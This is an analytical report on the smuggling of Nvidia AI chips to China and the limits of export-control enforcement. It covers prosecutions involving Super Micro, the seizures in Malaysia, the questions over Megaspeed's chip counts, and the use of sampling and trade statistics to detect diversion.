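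Far fewer than 7,000 chips may have reached China. Only the first load, of at most 480 chips, has a documented journey to Hong Kong, and it is less than a tenth of the total. The five relabelled shipments add an unknown number. Dennis writes that the scheme moved $160 million in chips before agents caught it, but that figure includes attempts. The two orders described above come to about 2,900 chips and $66 million, less than half of what Hsu agreed to buy. He was not the only supplier, since in two instances the pallets sent to the New Jersey warehouse came from a vendor in Massachusetts, which prosecutors had not charged.

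Gong is charged with conspiring to smuggle goods, and Yuan is charged with conspiring to violate the export control law. By early 2026, both had pleaded not guilty and faced a jury trial in Houston. The court had set Hsu's sentencing for 18 February 2026. EconoTimes reviewed five federal chip cases in December 2026 and mentioned guilty pleas, judgments and one decision to exclude key evidence, but did not say which case that decision affects.

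Lennart Heim, an independent AI policy analyst, told The Wire China that many people had suspected smuggling through Malaysia or Singapore, but this ring worked inside the United States, where law enforcement is much more active. He wondered how many other rings there were. BIS has limited means to find out. CyberScoop reports that Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, noted that a single shipment of high-end chips can cost more than the bureau spends on enforcement in a year.

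### The seizures in Malaysia

On 5 June 2026 Malaysian customs officers found 72 servers with advanced AI chips in the free commercial zone of Kuala Lumpur International Airport. The servers had arrived by air. Their paperwork listed them as "computer components" and Malaysia as a transit destination, according to The Standard's *Malaysia customs seizes AI chips worth 13 mln at Kuala Lumpur airport*. The Star's *Bid to smuggle AI chips worth RM52mil foiled in KLIA* (2026) reports that Zulkifli Muhammad, the airport's customs director, valued the servers at RM52.92 million, or about $13 million, including duties and taxes.

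That is about $180,000 per server, compared with $280,000 in the case of Greg Lui, the California reseller. The machines may have held older or fewer chips, or customs may have undervalued them. With eight chips each, the 72 servers would have contained 576 chips.

Zulkifli said the servers had come from one Asian country and were going to another. That route fits the pattern of shipments to China but does not prove that the buyer was Chinese. It also means American customs probably never had a chance to inspect the cargo, which left the inspection to officers at Asian airports.

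Customs announced the seizure three weeks after it happened. How much credit Malaysia's screening deserves depends on why officers went to the free zone that afternoon. If they picked the shipment because its weight or value did not fit the description, the same check should catch others. If an informant or a foreign agency gave them the flight number, the seizure is evidence of good information, and shipments that nobody reports could still get through.

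Malaysia seized another 30 servers in October 2026. The two seizures total 102 servers, about a ninth of the 917 in the Singapore charges against Shi Bingzhe.

### What Malaysia's permit rule leaves unrecorded

Malaysian officers could hold the June shipment because it had no permit. On 14 July 2025, the government announced that anyone exporting high-performance AI chips of US origin would need one (Fortune, 2025). The requirement also covers re-export and transshipment, so it applies to goods that are only moved between planes in a free zone. Officers who find AI chips leaving the country can therefore ask for the permit without having to prove that the chips are going to China.

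The rule also requires notice to the government. Fortune says notice is due at least 30 days before any such shipment, whereas Business Today's *Malaysian Customs Foil Attempts To Smuggle Advance Chip Worth US$13 Million* (2026) says that exporters must give notice if they suspect misuse or diversion. Notice of every shipment would give officials a month to ask about the buyer. If the duty depends on suspicion, the exporter decides whether officials hear about a shipment in advance, and an exporter who is part of the scheme will not report it.

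Malaysia requires no permit to import the chips. Suppose a company in Kuala Lumpur imports 100 AI servers in January and files an ordinary import entry, under a tariff code that also covers office servers. In June it sells 60 of them to another Malaysian company, and customs receives no form because nothing crosses a border. In August the second company flies the 60 servers out, declaring them as computer components, and does not apply for a permit. The permit system then has no record of the 60 servers.

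An official who later wants to know whether the 100 servers are still in Malaysia has no official list to start from. The permits show what honest exporters sent out, but without a matching record of what came in, no one can work out what should still be there. If no one applied for a permit in a given year, every chip may have stayed in the country, or some may have left illegally. A register of imported AI servers, with serial numbers and the address of each installation, would not stop the August flight, but it would let an inspector discover in September that 60 machines were gone.

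The US licence requirement of November 2026 partly fills this gap, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will now receive an application before the chips arrive, unless the recipient has a US parent company. According to Morrison Foerster, the requirement also covers transfers within Malaysia, so the sale in June would now need a licence. The rule has also given transit countries a reason to inspect more cargo. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and that the consequences could include import restrictions and a lower status in the US export control system.

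American licences don't cover servers that reached Malaysia before November, and the second company in the example would not apply for a licence from either the American or the Malaysian government. A customs officer at the airport in Kuala Lumpur who opens a crate and reads a server's serial number also needs someone in the United States, where the licence files are kept, to say which buyer and address the server was meant for.

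## Inspecting servers at the declared data centre

An inspector at a data centre can work from a list of the serial numbers that the server maker sold to that customer, which a customs officer at the airport doesn't have. If the listed servers are in the racks and running, the buyer has so far done what it promised. But in the largest American chip-smuggling case by value, prosecutors allege that after the real servers had left for China, the smugglers set out thousands of fake ones for inspectors to find.

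### What an inspector can verify

Counting the servers is the quickest check, but it doesn't show whether the chips are inside them. Serial numbers are better evidence. The server maker prints a serial number on a label and also stores it in the machine's electronics, and each AI chip has its own number, which the operator can read with Nvidia's software. A label can stay on a case after the chips are removed, so to confirm that the chips are there, the inspector has to get the server switched on, read the numbers electronically and preferably run a short calculation on the chips.

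Running the chips to test them is difficult at some sites. An eight-chip H100 server draws about 10 kilowatts at full load and needs cooling to match, so an inspector cannot simply plug one in on a warehouse floor. In a working data centre, the chips may be running a tenant's job, which the operator would have to interrupt. An inspector with many servers to check in a single day will be tempted to check only the labels.

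The server maker is well placed to carry out the visit because it knows what it built and which serial numbers it shipped, and it can refuse the next order if the customer doesn't allow an inspection. But it also earns money from that customer. Nvidia sometimes sends its own staff, as it did to Megaspeed's data centres. BIS also makes visits after delivery, which it calls "post-shipment verifications". Its officials have no stake in the sale, but they know the hardware less well than the server maker does.

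### The case against two Super Micro employees and a contractor

On 19 March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment of three people connected with Super Micro. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder of the company, a board member and its senior vice president of business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Liaw and Chang have pleaded not guilty. Sun initially pleaded not guilty but changed his plea to guilty on 8 October (Freifeld, 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*).

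Super Micro has not been charged, as the company pointed out in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) on the day prosecutors unsealed the indictment. A few days later, its chief executive wrote in *A Letter from CEO Charles Liang* (Liang, 2026) that the company appeared to be a victim of schemes that had deceived both federal authorities and its own compliance team.

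The US Department of Justice describes the alleged route in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*. Liaw and Chang directed executives of a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro assembled many of them in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1 in Southeast Asia. A logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China.

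Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, which was one in every 20 dollars Super Micro earned in the period, according to The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026). The $2.5 billion is the value of all the sales, though news reports often describe it all as smuggled. The only diverted amount the department specifies is at least $510 million, for servers that allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. Servers in other cases were priced at $280,000 to $400,000 each, so $510 million would buy roughly 1,300 to 1,800 machines, containing 10,000 to 15,000 chips, in about three weeks.

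### The audits of Company-1

Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious. Sales to Company-1 had jumped to nearly $100 million in the quarter that ended in June 2024, and that autumn Super Micro audited Company-1. The Star's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg investigation, gives most of the dates.

| Date | Event | Alleged or reported outcome |
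|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Super Micro audits Company-1 and pauses shipments | The pause is temporary |
| April 2025 | Super Micro's compliance team pauses shipments again | The team lifts the pause quickly |
| Late April to mid-May 2025 | No known check | At least $510 million of servers go to China |
| August 2025 | Super Micro audits Company-1 a second time | Sun stages dummy servers in warehouses |
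| Several days later | BIS asks for a hold on all shipments to Company-1 | The hold is still in force in March 2026 |
| December 2025 | Commerce Department plans a post-shipment verification | Sun and another broker prepare dummies again |

The April pause could have prevented the most damage. A seller can stop shipping on suspicion of smuggling alone, and no more servers leave while the pause lasts. But someone inside the company can lift it. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked to remove such holds, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment.

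Chang also allegedly helped to produce false leases so that Company-1 would appear to have enough data centre space for everything it was buying. An auditor can roughly test such a claim by checking the site's electricity supply. For $2.5 billion, a customer could buy between 6,000 and 9,000 servers, which would draw some 60 to 90 megawatts at full load, not counting cooling. Two cooperating companies can easily write a false lease, but a connection of that size involves a power utility, and the auditor can ask the utility about it.

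Prosecutors say that for the August audit, the group set out thousands of "dummies", non-working replicas of Super Micro's servers, where Company-1 was supposedly storing its purchases. Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor. KEYT, a Californian television station, reports that one auditor was allegedly off-site, enjoying entertainment paid for by Company-1, and received Sun's photographs and videos of the staged servers instead of seeing them in person.

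Replicas with the right labels would pass a count and a check of serial numbers. They would fail as soon as someone tried to start one, but these were in a warehouse, where nobody expects a server to run. Their storage there should itself have prompted questions, because chips become outdated quickly and buyers normally want them installed as soon as possible. A delayed data centre could explain a few weeks in storage, but Company-1 had been buying for more than a year.

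Before the Commerce Department's inspection in December, Sun and another broker allegedly reused some of the same dummies. They used a hair dryer to remove labels and serial number stickers, attached these to the dummies and their boxes, and repacked the dummies in Super Micro's packaging. Surveillance cameras recorded them. The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war* treats the hair dryer as evidence that the export controls amount to an honour system. That is a fair description of a check limited to labels and serial numbers. An official who had a few of the machines opened or connected to power would have discovered that they were dummies without any special equipment.

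### How the scheme came out

It is unclear from the accounts of the indictment what first exposed the scheme. BIS asked for its hold within days of the August audit, so the audit may have raised a doubt that someone passed on, or BIS may already have been watching Company-1. Either way, officials had grounds for suspicion months before the December inspection, and it is not clear whether the dummies fooled them. Liang wrote that the schemes deceived the authorities, but the Department of Justice describes the December staging only as an attempt to pass the inspection.

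A policy brief from FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, calls the case a major success for federal law enforcement. The prosecution may prove successful, but the hold came late for keeping chips out of China, about three months after the alleged diversion of at least $510 million worth of hardware.

Even a poor inspection seems to have made the deception harder to carry out, though. In Singapore, the alleged fraud on the server makers required little more than false statements about the end user. Here, the accused allegedly had to obtain thousands of replicas, fill rented warehouses with them and handle the stickers in front of cameras. Photographs of the dummies and of Sun preparing them are now part of the case.

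Prosecutors have not named Company-1. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that it is OBON, a Bangkok company, and that Alibaba was among the final customers. When Bloomberg published its report in May 2026, US authorities had not publicly accused either company of wrongdoing. Alibaba denied any business relationship with Super Micro or OBON and said it had never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centres. Bloomberg could not reach OBON. In 2024, OBON had announced that it would install Nvidia servers in a small data centre in Bangkok. If OBON is Company-1, that plan would be hard to reconcile with 60 megawatts of equipment.

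A Bloomberg reporter also visited OBON's official address. Building staff said that OBON employees worked there but refused the reporter entry, and the lobby directory did not list the company. The only telephone number on OBON's website was disconnected. A seller could make the same visit cheaply, but the reporter went after the indictment, so we can't tell from this visit what a seller would have found in 2024.

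### Where the American case stands

Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls, to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The plea makes it much harder to argue that there was no conspiracy, but it does not establish what Liaw or Chang knew or did.

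On 8 December 2026 prosecutors unsealed an indictment that replaces the earlier one and adds a defendant, Shuwei "Sam" Shao. The US Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that he conspired with Liaw and Chang, and that the diversion was partly on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers. Broadband Breakfast's *Chinese CEO Working on Behalf of Megaspeed Diverted Nvidia Chips to China* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes Shao as a Chinese electronics executive and calls the Megaspeed allegation the administration's most definitive against the company so far. The new charges are also unproven.

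The court had postponed Liaw's trial from November 2026 to March 2027. Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*, reports that Liaw's lawyer had disclosed a grand jury subpoena to Super Micro that might produce documents useful to the defence. Super Micro's independent directors finished their own inquiry in August and found no evidence that current senior managers had known of the alleged scheme, or that the company had sold controlled products to banned buyers. But the company disciplined employees in sales, technical support and business development for breaking its policies or code of conduct, and dismissed some of them.

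### The Taiwanese charges of August 2026

On 24 August 2026 prosecutors in Keelung, a port city in northern Taiwan, announced charges against nine people over a smaller scheme in which the declared data centre was in Taiwan itself. The order was for 130 Super Micro servers with the B300, a successor to the B200. According to the Taipei Times (2026), false end-user documents stated that the buyer would install the servers at a rented server facility. Prosecutors say 74 of them went to customers in China. Customs officers stopped the other 56, supposedly bound for a company in Japan, after noticing irregularities in the export.

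According to The Korea Times (2026), 50 of the 74 went through Indonesia, eight through Japan and the rest directly. The accused include one employee of Nvidia, two of Super Micro, one of Albatron Technology and one of Chief Telecom. Eight of the nine face charges of breach of trust and forgery, and the ninth is accused over money allegedly siphoned from a distributor. As in Singapore, prosecutors had to rely on other offences, because sending the chips to China against American rules is not a crime in Taiwan. They asked for sentences of up to five years for seven of the accused. Nvidia and Super Micro did not immediately comment, and the charges are unproven.

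A site visit should have stopped this order. Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) reports that any order above eight servers required a site inspection, and that the rented site lacked power. At 10 kilowatts or more each, 130 servers need at least 1.3 megawatts, so an honest inspector would have had reason to question the order. An Nvidia manager allegedly reported that the verification had taken place. If so, nobody needed dummy servers to fool an inspector, because the false report came from inside the company responsible for checking.

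Customs did better than the site inspection, catching 43% of the servers. Knowing which irregularities the officers noticed would be useful, since other ports could look for the same ones.

The two cases involve the same server maker, and Gerut describes the Taiwanese investigation as parallel to the American one, but the published charges do not link them as one scheme. The American indictment concerns a buyer elsewhere in Southeast Asia and names the H100, H200 and B200, while the Keelung case concerns a site in Taiwan and the B300. Chang worked in Super Micro's Taiwan office, and the Keelung prosecutors did not publish the full names of the people they charged, so some overlap is possible.

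### How many servers to check

Inspectors can't test thousands of servers in a day, but they can detect a large shortfall by checking a small random sample. Suppose a customer has bought 1,000 servers and 100 are missing. Each serial number picked at random has a 90% chance of belonging to a server that is there, so the chance that 30 random picks are all there is 0.9 to the 30th power, or about 4%. Thirty checks would expose the gap about 96 times in 100. The figure would be almost the same for a customer with 10,000 servers if 10% were missing, because it depends almost entirely on the share that is missing.

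Small gaps are much easier to overlook. If only 1% of the servers are missing, an inspector who makes 30 checks will overlook the gap 74% of the time, and would need about 300 checks to reduce that to 5%.

The inspector has to draw the sample from the seller's list, because picking racks at random inside the building will only select servers that are there. It is worse if the customer chooses the servers, as with the photographs that Sun supplied.

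All of this assumes that the inspector can tell a real server from a fake. Let *m* be the share of servers that are missing and *r* the chance that the inspector recognises a replica standing in for one of them. Then *n* random checks fail to find the problem with probability

(1 − *m* × *r*)^*n*

If 10% of the servers are missing and the inspector recognises every replica checked, 30 checks have the 4% chance of finding none given above. If the inspector recognises only half the replicas, that chance rises to 21%. If the inspector reads only labels, and the labels are convincing, *r* is zero and the checks never find a replica, even if every real server has gone and the inspector reads every label.

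The formula also assumes that each check is independent, which overstates the chance of detecting replicas. Replicas built to the same pattern tend to fool the same person in the same way, so checking thirty labels reveals little more than checking one. An auditor at Company-1's warehouses would have learned more in a day by opening and starting five randomly chosen machines than by reading several hundred labels.

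Sampling paperwork has the same weakness. In 2024 a Super Micro board member reviewed 11 export transactions and found no evidence that anyone had tried to evade export controls. According to Gerut, the dates in the court records indicate that the alleged scheme was under way at the time. Company-1 brought in about a twentieth of Super Micro's earnings over the two years. If each transaction had a one-in-20 chance of being Company-1's, a random sample of 11 would have had a 57% chance of including none of its transactions. Even reviewing one of Company-1's orders might not have exposed the scheme, because the file would have contained documents naming Company-1 as the end user.

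### Advance notice and insiders

Inspectors will find it hard to visit without some warning, because data centres control who enters and a foreign government will want to know that American officials are coming. The warning gives a dishonest customer time to prepare, as Sun and the other broker allegedly did in December. Inspectors can reduce this risk by announcing the date but not saying which servers they will check until they arrive. An operator with the real machines can then take them to any serial number on the list and start that server, whereas a relabelled replica might carry the right number but would not start.

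Insiders are harder to deal with. Liaw was a co-founder and director, and Company-1 was at one point Super Micro's eleventh most profitable customer. To cut off Company-1, a compliance officer would have had to oppose one of the most senior people in the company over one of its best accounts. Super Micro stood to lose far more from a scandal than it could earn from Company-1. Quartz (2026) reports that Super Micro's shares fell 33% in the trading session after the indictment. But the people who allegedly protected the account worked in sales and business development, where a big customer counts as a success.

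A check by a second company can help if its staff are honest, as the chip manufacturer's check probably did with the first of the two failed Thai orders. In the Keelung case, such a check allegedly failed because the scheme had members at both Nvidia and Super Micro. Sending the auditors' readings directly to BIS as well as to the seller would make such collusion riskier, because a false report would then be a false statement to the government. Engineers have also proposed checking the chips remotely, partly so that the evidence would not depend on a visitor's word.

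Even a thorough and honest inspector checks only the servers on their list, and Super Micro's list contains only what Super Micro sold. A customer that had also bought from Dell and two resellers could pass a Super Micro audit with every Super Micro server in place while the other suppliers' servers were in China. Finding those servers requires comparing the total the customer imported, from every supplier, with what is installed at all of its sites.

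## Megaspeed and the count of imported against installed chips

Journalists have tried to compare how many chips were imported and how many were installed by Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. Megaspeed reportedly acquired more than 136,000 Nvidia chips, about 50,000 more than Nvidia had counted in figures it gave US officials. Nobody has proved that Megaspeed sent any of those 50,000 chips to China, and they could have been in several lawful places.

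### How stock accounting works

A shop detects theft by comparing what it bought with what it has sold and what is left on the shelves. Stock accounting for AI chips is the same subtraction. On any chosen date,

unexplained chips = imported − installed − stored − in transit − lawfully resold, returned or scrapped

The import figure comes from customs entries. Data companies sell shipment records for some countries. The importer fills in the customs entry, so the figure isn't independent evidence. But an importer in Malaysia has had little reason to disguise AI servers, since the country requires a permit only to export them. The other figures come from site visits, warehouse receipts, resale contracts and export papers.

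The method covers purchases from every supplier, but it can find only large gaps. A server that goes abroad for repair and comes back may be counted as two imports, and so may one that lands in Singapore before moving to Malaysia. Inspectors also tend to miss some installed chips. Both errors make the gap look bigger than it is. A 5% error in a count of 136,000 is 6,800 chips, almost as many as in all of Operation Gatekeeper, including attempted smuggling. A gap of 50,000 chips, or 37% of the total, is hard to explain by double counting unless the records are very poor.

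### Where the figures come from

EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* gives the total of more than 136,000 chips and puts all the Nvidia hardware that Megaspeed reportedly acquired since 2023 at $4.6 billion to $4.8 billion. C4ADS (2026) also gives $4.6 billion, for 2022 to 2025, but credits Bloomberg and The New York Times, so it is probably the same figure and not a second measurement.

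The chips cost $4.6 billion, or about $34,000 each, including their share of the server. Servers in the American prosecutions cost $35,000 to $50,000 per chip, so the number of chips and their total value are roughly consistent.

Bloomberg reported the gap, and *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises that reporting. Nvidia told US officials how many chips Megaspeed had bought through Nvidia's hardware partners, and Bloomberg found that this count was 50,000 too low. If Bloomberg measured the shortfall against the 136,000 chips, Nvidia had counted about 86,000.

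Nvidia's figure was thus a count of sales. The comparison shows first of all that Nvidia's list of Megaspeed's purchases was incomplete, which may be a worse problem for an inspector than chips missing from the racks. Inspectors working from a list of 86,000 chips could find every one of them and learn nothing about the other 50,000. If the list were complete, ten serial numbers picked at random from it would include at least one of those 50,000 about 99 times in 100.

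Nvidia's list could have been incomplete even if nobody at Nvidia hid anything, because the company has to ask the server makers what they delivered to Megaspeed. One of these suppliers, Aivres, has links to Inspur, a Chinese server group that the US Commerce Department blacklisted in 2023. The links do not by themselves make any sale to Megaspeed unlawful, but they give an outsider a reason to want the sales figures from someone other than Aivres.

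A list of sales to Megaspeed would also omit purchases made in other companies' names. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told senators on 3 December 2026 that Nvidia was still investigating companies linked to Megaspeed (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Nvidia had learned of some of these companies from recent press reports.

### Lawful explanations for the gap

Different dates could explain a good part of the gap. Malaysian trade records show that in November 2025 Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300 chips (a more powerful product of the same generation as the B200), worth about $787 million. If the 136,000 includes these chips and Nvidia made its count before they arrived, they account for about a third of the gap.

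Chips in storage could explain more of the gap between imported and installed chips. Huang testified that some of Megaspeed's equipment was still in boxes before deployment, according to The News International's *Nvidia cut off Megaspeed after resistance to AI chip inspections, Huang says* (2026). In December 2025 Nvidia told Bloomberg that it had checked additional warehouses and found the missing hardware there, but it did not say how many chips it found. Finding all 50,000 would close the gap, but if Nvidia found only 20,000, the remaining 30,000 would be worth about $1 billion.

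Storage is a less convincing explanation for the gap between imported and installed chips if it lasts many months. At $34,000 each, 50,000 chips are worth $1.7 billion, which is a lot to leave unused even if a data centre is late.

Electricity offers a separate check, as with Company-1. At 10 kilowatts per eight-chip server, 136,000 chips would need about 170 megawatts, not counting cooling, and newer chips need more. US officials had noticed Megaspeed's imports were out of proportion to its disclosed data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties*. If those sites had too little power, many of the chips could not have been running there, but they could still have been in a nearby warehouse, at an undisclosed site or in China.

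Before the US rule of November 2026, Megaspeed could also have lawfully resold servers to another Malaysian company. Contracts and bank payments would show such sales, but an outsider working from import records would see only that fewer chips were installed than imported.

### What inspectors reported

Nvidia and the US government both sent people to check on Megaspeed at about the time that Nvidia stopped selling to it. BIS agents and Singaporean law enforcement officials carried out an end-use check in June 2025 and interviewed Alice Huang, Megaspeed's founder and its chief executive at the time. (She is not related to Jensen Huang.) The US Department of Commerce and Department of Justice disclosed the visit in November 2026 but did not give a chip count or an address. The presence of Singaporean officers suggests that the check took place in Singapore, in which case it cannot have covered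 the servers in Malaysia.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce Department opens an investigation into Megaspeed |
| February 2025 | Singapore police and customs begin investigating Megaspeed and other companies |
| May 2025 | Commerce investigators ask Nvidia for its sales records |
| June 2025 | Nvidia bars sales to Megaspeed; BIS and Singaporean officers carry out their check |
| Mid-November 2025 | Nvidia tells Bloomberg that its checks found everything where it should be |
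| November 2025 | 17,544 GB300 chips arrive in Malaysia for Megaspeed |
| December 2025 | Nvidia tells Bloomberg that it has checked more warehouses |
| November 2026 | Megaspeed announces its own count; US departments confirm a criminal investigation |

Jensen Huang told the Senate that Nvidia had met resistance when it tried to examine certain units, and that its general counsel, Tim Teter, then put Megaspeed on the no-ship list. If that resistance led to the ban, Nvidia's inspections did what they were meant to do. Stanciuc describes a different explanation, from a person familiar with a call between Teter and a White House official, who told Bloomberg that Teter had attributed the break to bad publicity around Alice Huang. The ban also came a month after investigators asked for the sales records, so the government may have prompted it.

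By mid-November 2025 Nvidia was satisfied that all the hardware was where it should be. It may have gained access to the disputed units by then. But it had told Washington that it had visited eight data centre operators, and two of them told Bloomberg that they held no Megaspeed hardware. An operator might not know whose servers a tenant keeps in a locked room, or Megaspeed might have moved the machines out after the visit. Nvidia could settle this by giving the date of each visit and the serial numbers it read there, but it declined to comment.

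The GB300 shipment is harder to explain. Nvidia says it has banned all sales and shipments to Megaspeed since June 2025, except for parts and replacement components that Commerce has allowed. The shipment contained 17,544 chips, about 13% of everything Megaspeed reportedly acquired, which is far too many for repairs. The GB300 was also so new that a server maker is very unlikely to have had thousands in stock when the ban began. A partner or reseller may have supplied Megaspeed despite the ban, or the import records may name the wrong recipient. If the records are right, Nvidia's ban did not stop Megaspeed from receiving $787 million worth of chips five months after it began. As of November 2026, Megaspeed was still an official Nvidia Cloud Partner.

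Tom's Hardware reports that Malaysia has since begun to investigate whether servers imported by Megaspeed's subsidiary there, Speedmatrix, later left the country. The Malaysian authorities can compare Speedmatrix's import entries with export entries, which would supply one of the figures missing from the comparison of imported and installed chips, though only for declared exports.

### Who owns Megaspeed

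Even if every chip were found installed in Malaysia, some of the purchases might have been unlawful. The US licence requirement for companies with a Chinese parent applies wherever they install the chips, so the legality of Megaspeed's purchases depends partly on who owns and controls the company.

According to Tom's Hardware, Megaspeed was formerly called 7Road International and grew out of a Chinese gaming business with ties to the state. In October 2025 two Straits Times reporters tried to find Tan Yong Pong, the Singaporean behind the company, but could not establish where he was (Cheong and Lim, 2025, *The Megaspeed Mystery*). At the address of his firm, Monster Investment, they found a co-working space whose receptionist had no record of the firm.

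C4ADS examined Megaspeed's corporate structure and found a network of ultimate beneficial owners, the people who profit from or control a company through others. It concluded only that these owners "may have ties" to China. It did not identify a Chinese parent company, and an owner's personal or business ties to China would not by themselves trigger the licence requirement.

Singapore police investigated Alice Huang as one of Megaspeed's key controllers and concluded in February 2026 that there was insufficient evidence that she had committed any offence. But they judged that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role, and barred her from returning to the country, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). If police who can question people and seize records had trouble establishing who ran Megaspeed, a supplier's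 screening department would probably do no better.

Nvidia approved Megaspeed within four days of the company's creation in 2023, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). Four days is very little time to trace the owners of a new private company, though Nvidia may already have known the people involved from the earlier business.

### Chips that the count would miss

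Comparing Megaspeed's imported and installed chips could miss smuggled chips, because another company may have imported them. In the Super Micro case, Company-1 was the buyer on paper, but prosecutors allege that part of the diversion was on behalf of Megaspeed, which is not a defendant. If that unproven allegation is true, the servers may never have appeared in Megaspeed's import records, and an auditor could account for all 136,000 chips without finding them.

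*Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026) reports that Bloomberg found restricted chips listed in loan documents filed with Chinese regulators. Shanghai Shuoyao had pledged a GB300 rack at a data centre linked to Alice Huang as security for a 96 million yuan loan. The filing gave the rack's serial number, which Bloomberg entered in a public warranty database and learned that the Taiwanese company Gigabyte had built the rack.

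The tracing stopped there because Gigabyte declined to identify the first buyer, citing company policy. Gigabyte said it complies with the law. Shuoyao described its ties to Megaspeed as "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation".

A second company, Shanghai Kezhan, listed a server of the same chip generation at the site, and 32 H200 servers, in connection with a loan in late 2025. The first licensed H200s reached China only in August 2026, so the H200 servers apparently did not come through the lawful channel.

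At the Senate hearing, Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, treated the Shanghai chips as belonging to Megaspeed. She accused Huang of lying when he said he had counted every one of Megaspeed's chips, according to the transcript in *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony* (Decoding Fox News, 2026). The loan filings are strong evidence that restricted chips reached the site, but they do not show that Megaspeed owned them. A good test would be to compare the rack's serial number with the servers in Megaspeed's November 2025 shipment, which Gigabyte or Nvidia could probably do the same day.

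### Whether a vendor can be the only inspector

According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in big blow to AI boom* (2026), Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November 2026 after reports of a relationship with Alice Huang, whom US authorities reportedly suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. Beijing denies the allegation. Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November, saying that its board, after input from senior US officials, was confident that his return posed no national security risk (Nolan, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*, 2026).

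A Justice Department official told Newsweek on 3 December that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. But outsiders who must rely on Nvidia's account of what is in Megaspeed's racks cannot tell whether commercial or personal ties affected the inspections, and Nvidia cannot easily prove that they did not.

The case for using the vendor as an inspector is still good, because Nvidia has much the same knowledge and leverage as a server maker. Nvidia also had less to lose from cutting off Megaspeed than Super Micro did from cutting off Company-1. Megaspeed's $4.6 billion of hardware over about three years is small compared with Nvidia's revenue of $130 billion in the fiscal year to January 2025 alone.

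Nvidia may not have told the government what it learned. When asked at the hearing whether Nvidia had told the Commerce Department about its concerns at the time, Huang could not immediately say and promised to find out. A BIS agent would want to know before an inspection that a customer had refused to open certain boxes. If Nvidia did not share this, the agents who visited in June 2025 may have lacked their best lead.

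In August 2025 Nvidia's lawyer, Teter, emailed BIS officials about the case, and they declined to meet him, according to an unnamed official cited in Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department*. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) links the later pause in the inquiry to this intervention. Public Trust Tracker attributes the pause to a request from the Justice Department, which now leads the criminal investigation. Commerce says it acted "strictly by the book".

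Splitting the count among several parties would reduce these problems. Nvidia and the server makers could each give BIS their lists of serial numbers, Malaysian customs could supply the import entries, and an inspector paid by neither Nvidia nor Megaspeed could visit the sites. If one company then left 50,000 chips out of the count, another list would show them.

### Megaspeed's own count

Megaspeed says it takes its export control obligations "extremely seriously" and has cooperated with US inspections. On 12 November 2026 it announced that an American law firm would lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips and independently verify its compliance practices, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). The company had announced no result by early December, and Public Trust Tracker listed no public charges against it as of 1 December.

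A law firm can do this job well, but Megaspeed is the client and would normally decide how much of the firm's findings to release. The result would be more convincing if the firm published chip counts for each site and let BIS check the serial numbers. The firm would also have to count every site as of the same date, or record each serial number, to avoid counting a server twice if it moves between data centres. That may be difficult now that Megaspeed's largest landlord has dropped it as a tenant.

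The census also needs a starting list from outside the company, because Megaspeed's asset register may be incomplete too. Malaysian import entries and the server makers' delivery records would supply the missing names and numbers, including those for the 17,544 chips that arrived after Nvidia's ban.

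## What trade statistics show

Megaspeed's census can at best account for one company's chips, while trade statistics cover every company that files customs papers. Most governments publish these statistics monthly. Analysts have used them to look for AI servers moving through Southeast Asia, and a comparison of Malaysian and Chinese records for 2024 and 2025 showed a $3.2 billion discrepancy.

### What a tariff code covers

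Customs services around the world classify goods with the same list of codes, the Harmonized System, which has no six-digit code reserved for AI servers. The four-digit heading 8471 covers computers of every kind, from laptops to AI servers. Within it, laptops have their own six-digit code, 8471.30, while servers usually fall under 8471.50, which covers both eight-chip AI servers and $10,000 office servers. Baseboards with AI chips often ship under 8473.30, the code for computer parts.

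Countries can add their own digits to the shared six-digit product codes. *Trade in AI-Related Products* uses a language model to match the ten-digit codes in US trade data to products used in building and running AI infrastructure. These products made up 23% of US imports in 2025. But the extra digits differ from country to country, so comparisons between two countries' records can use only the first six.

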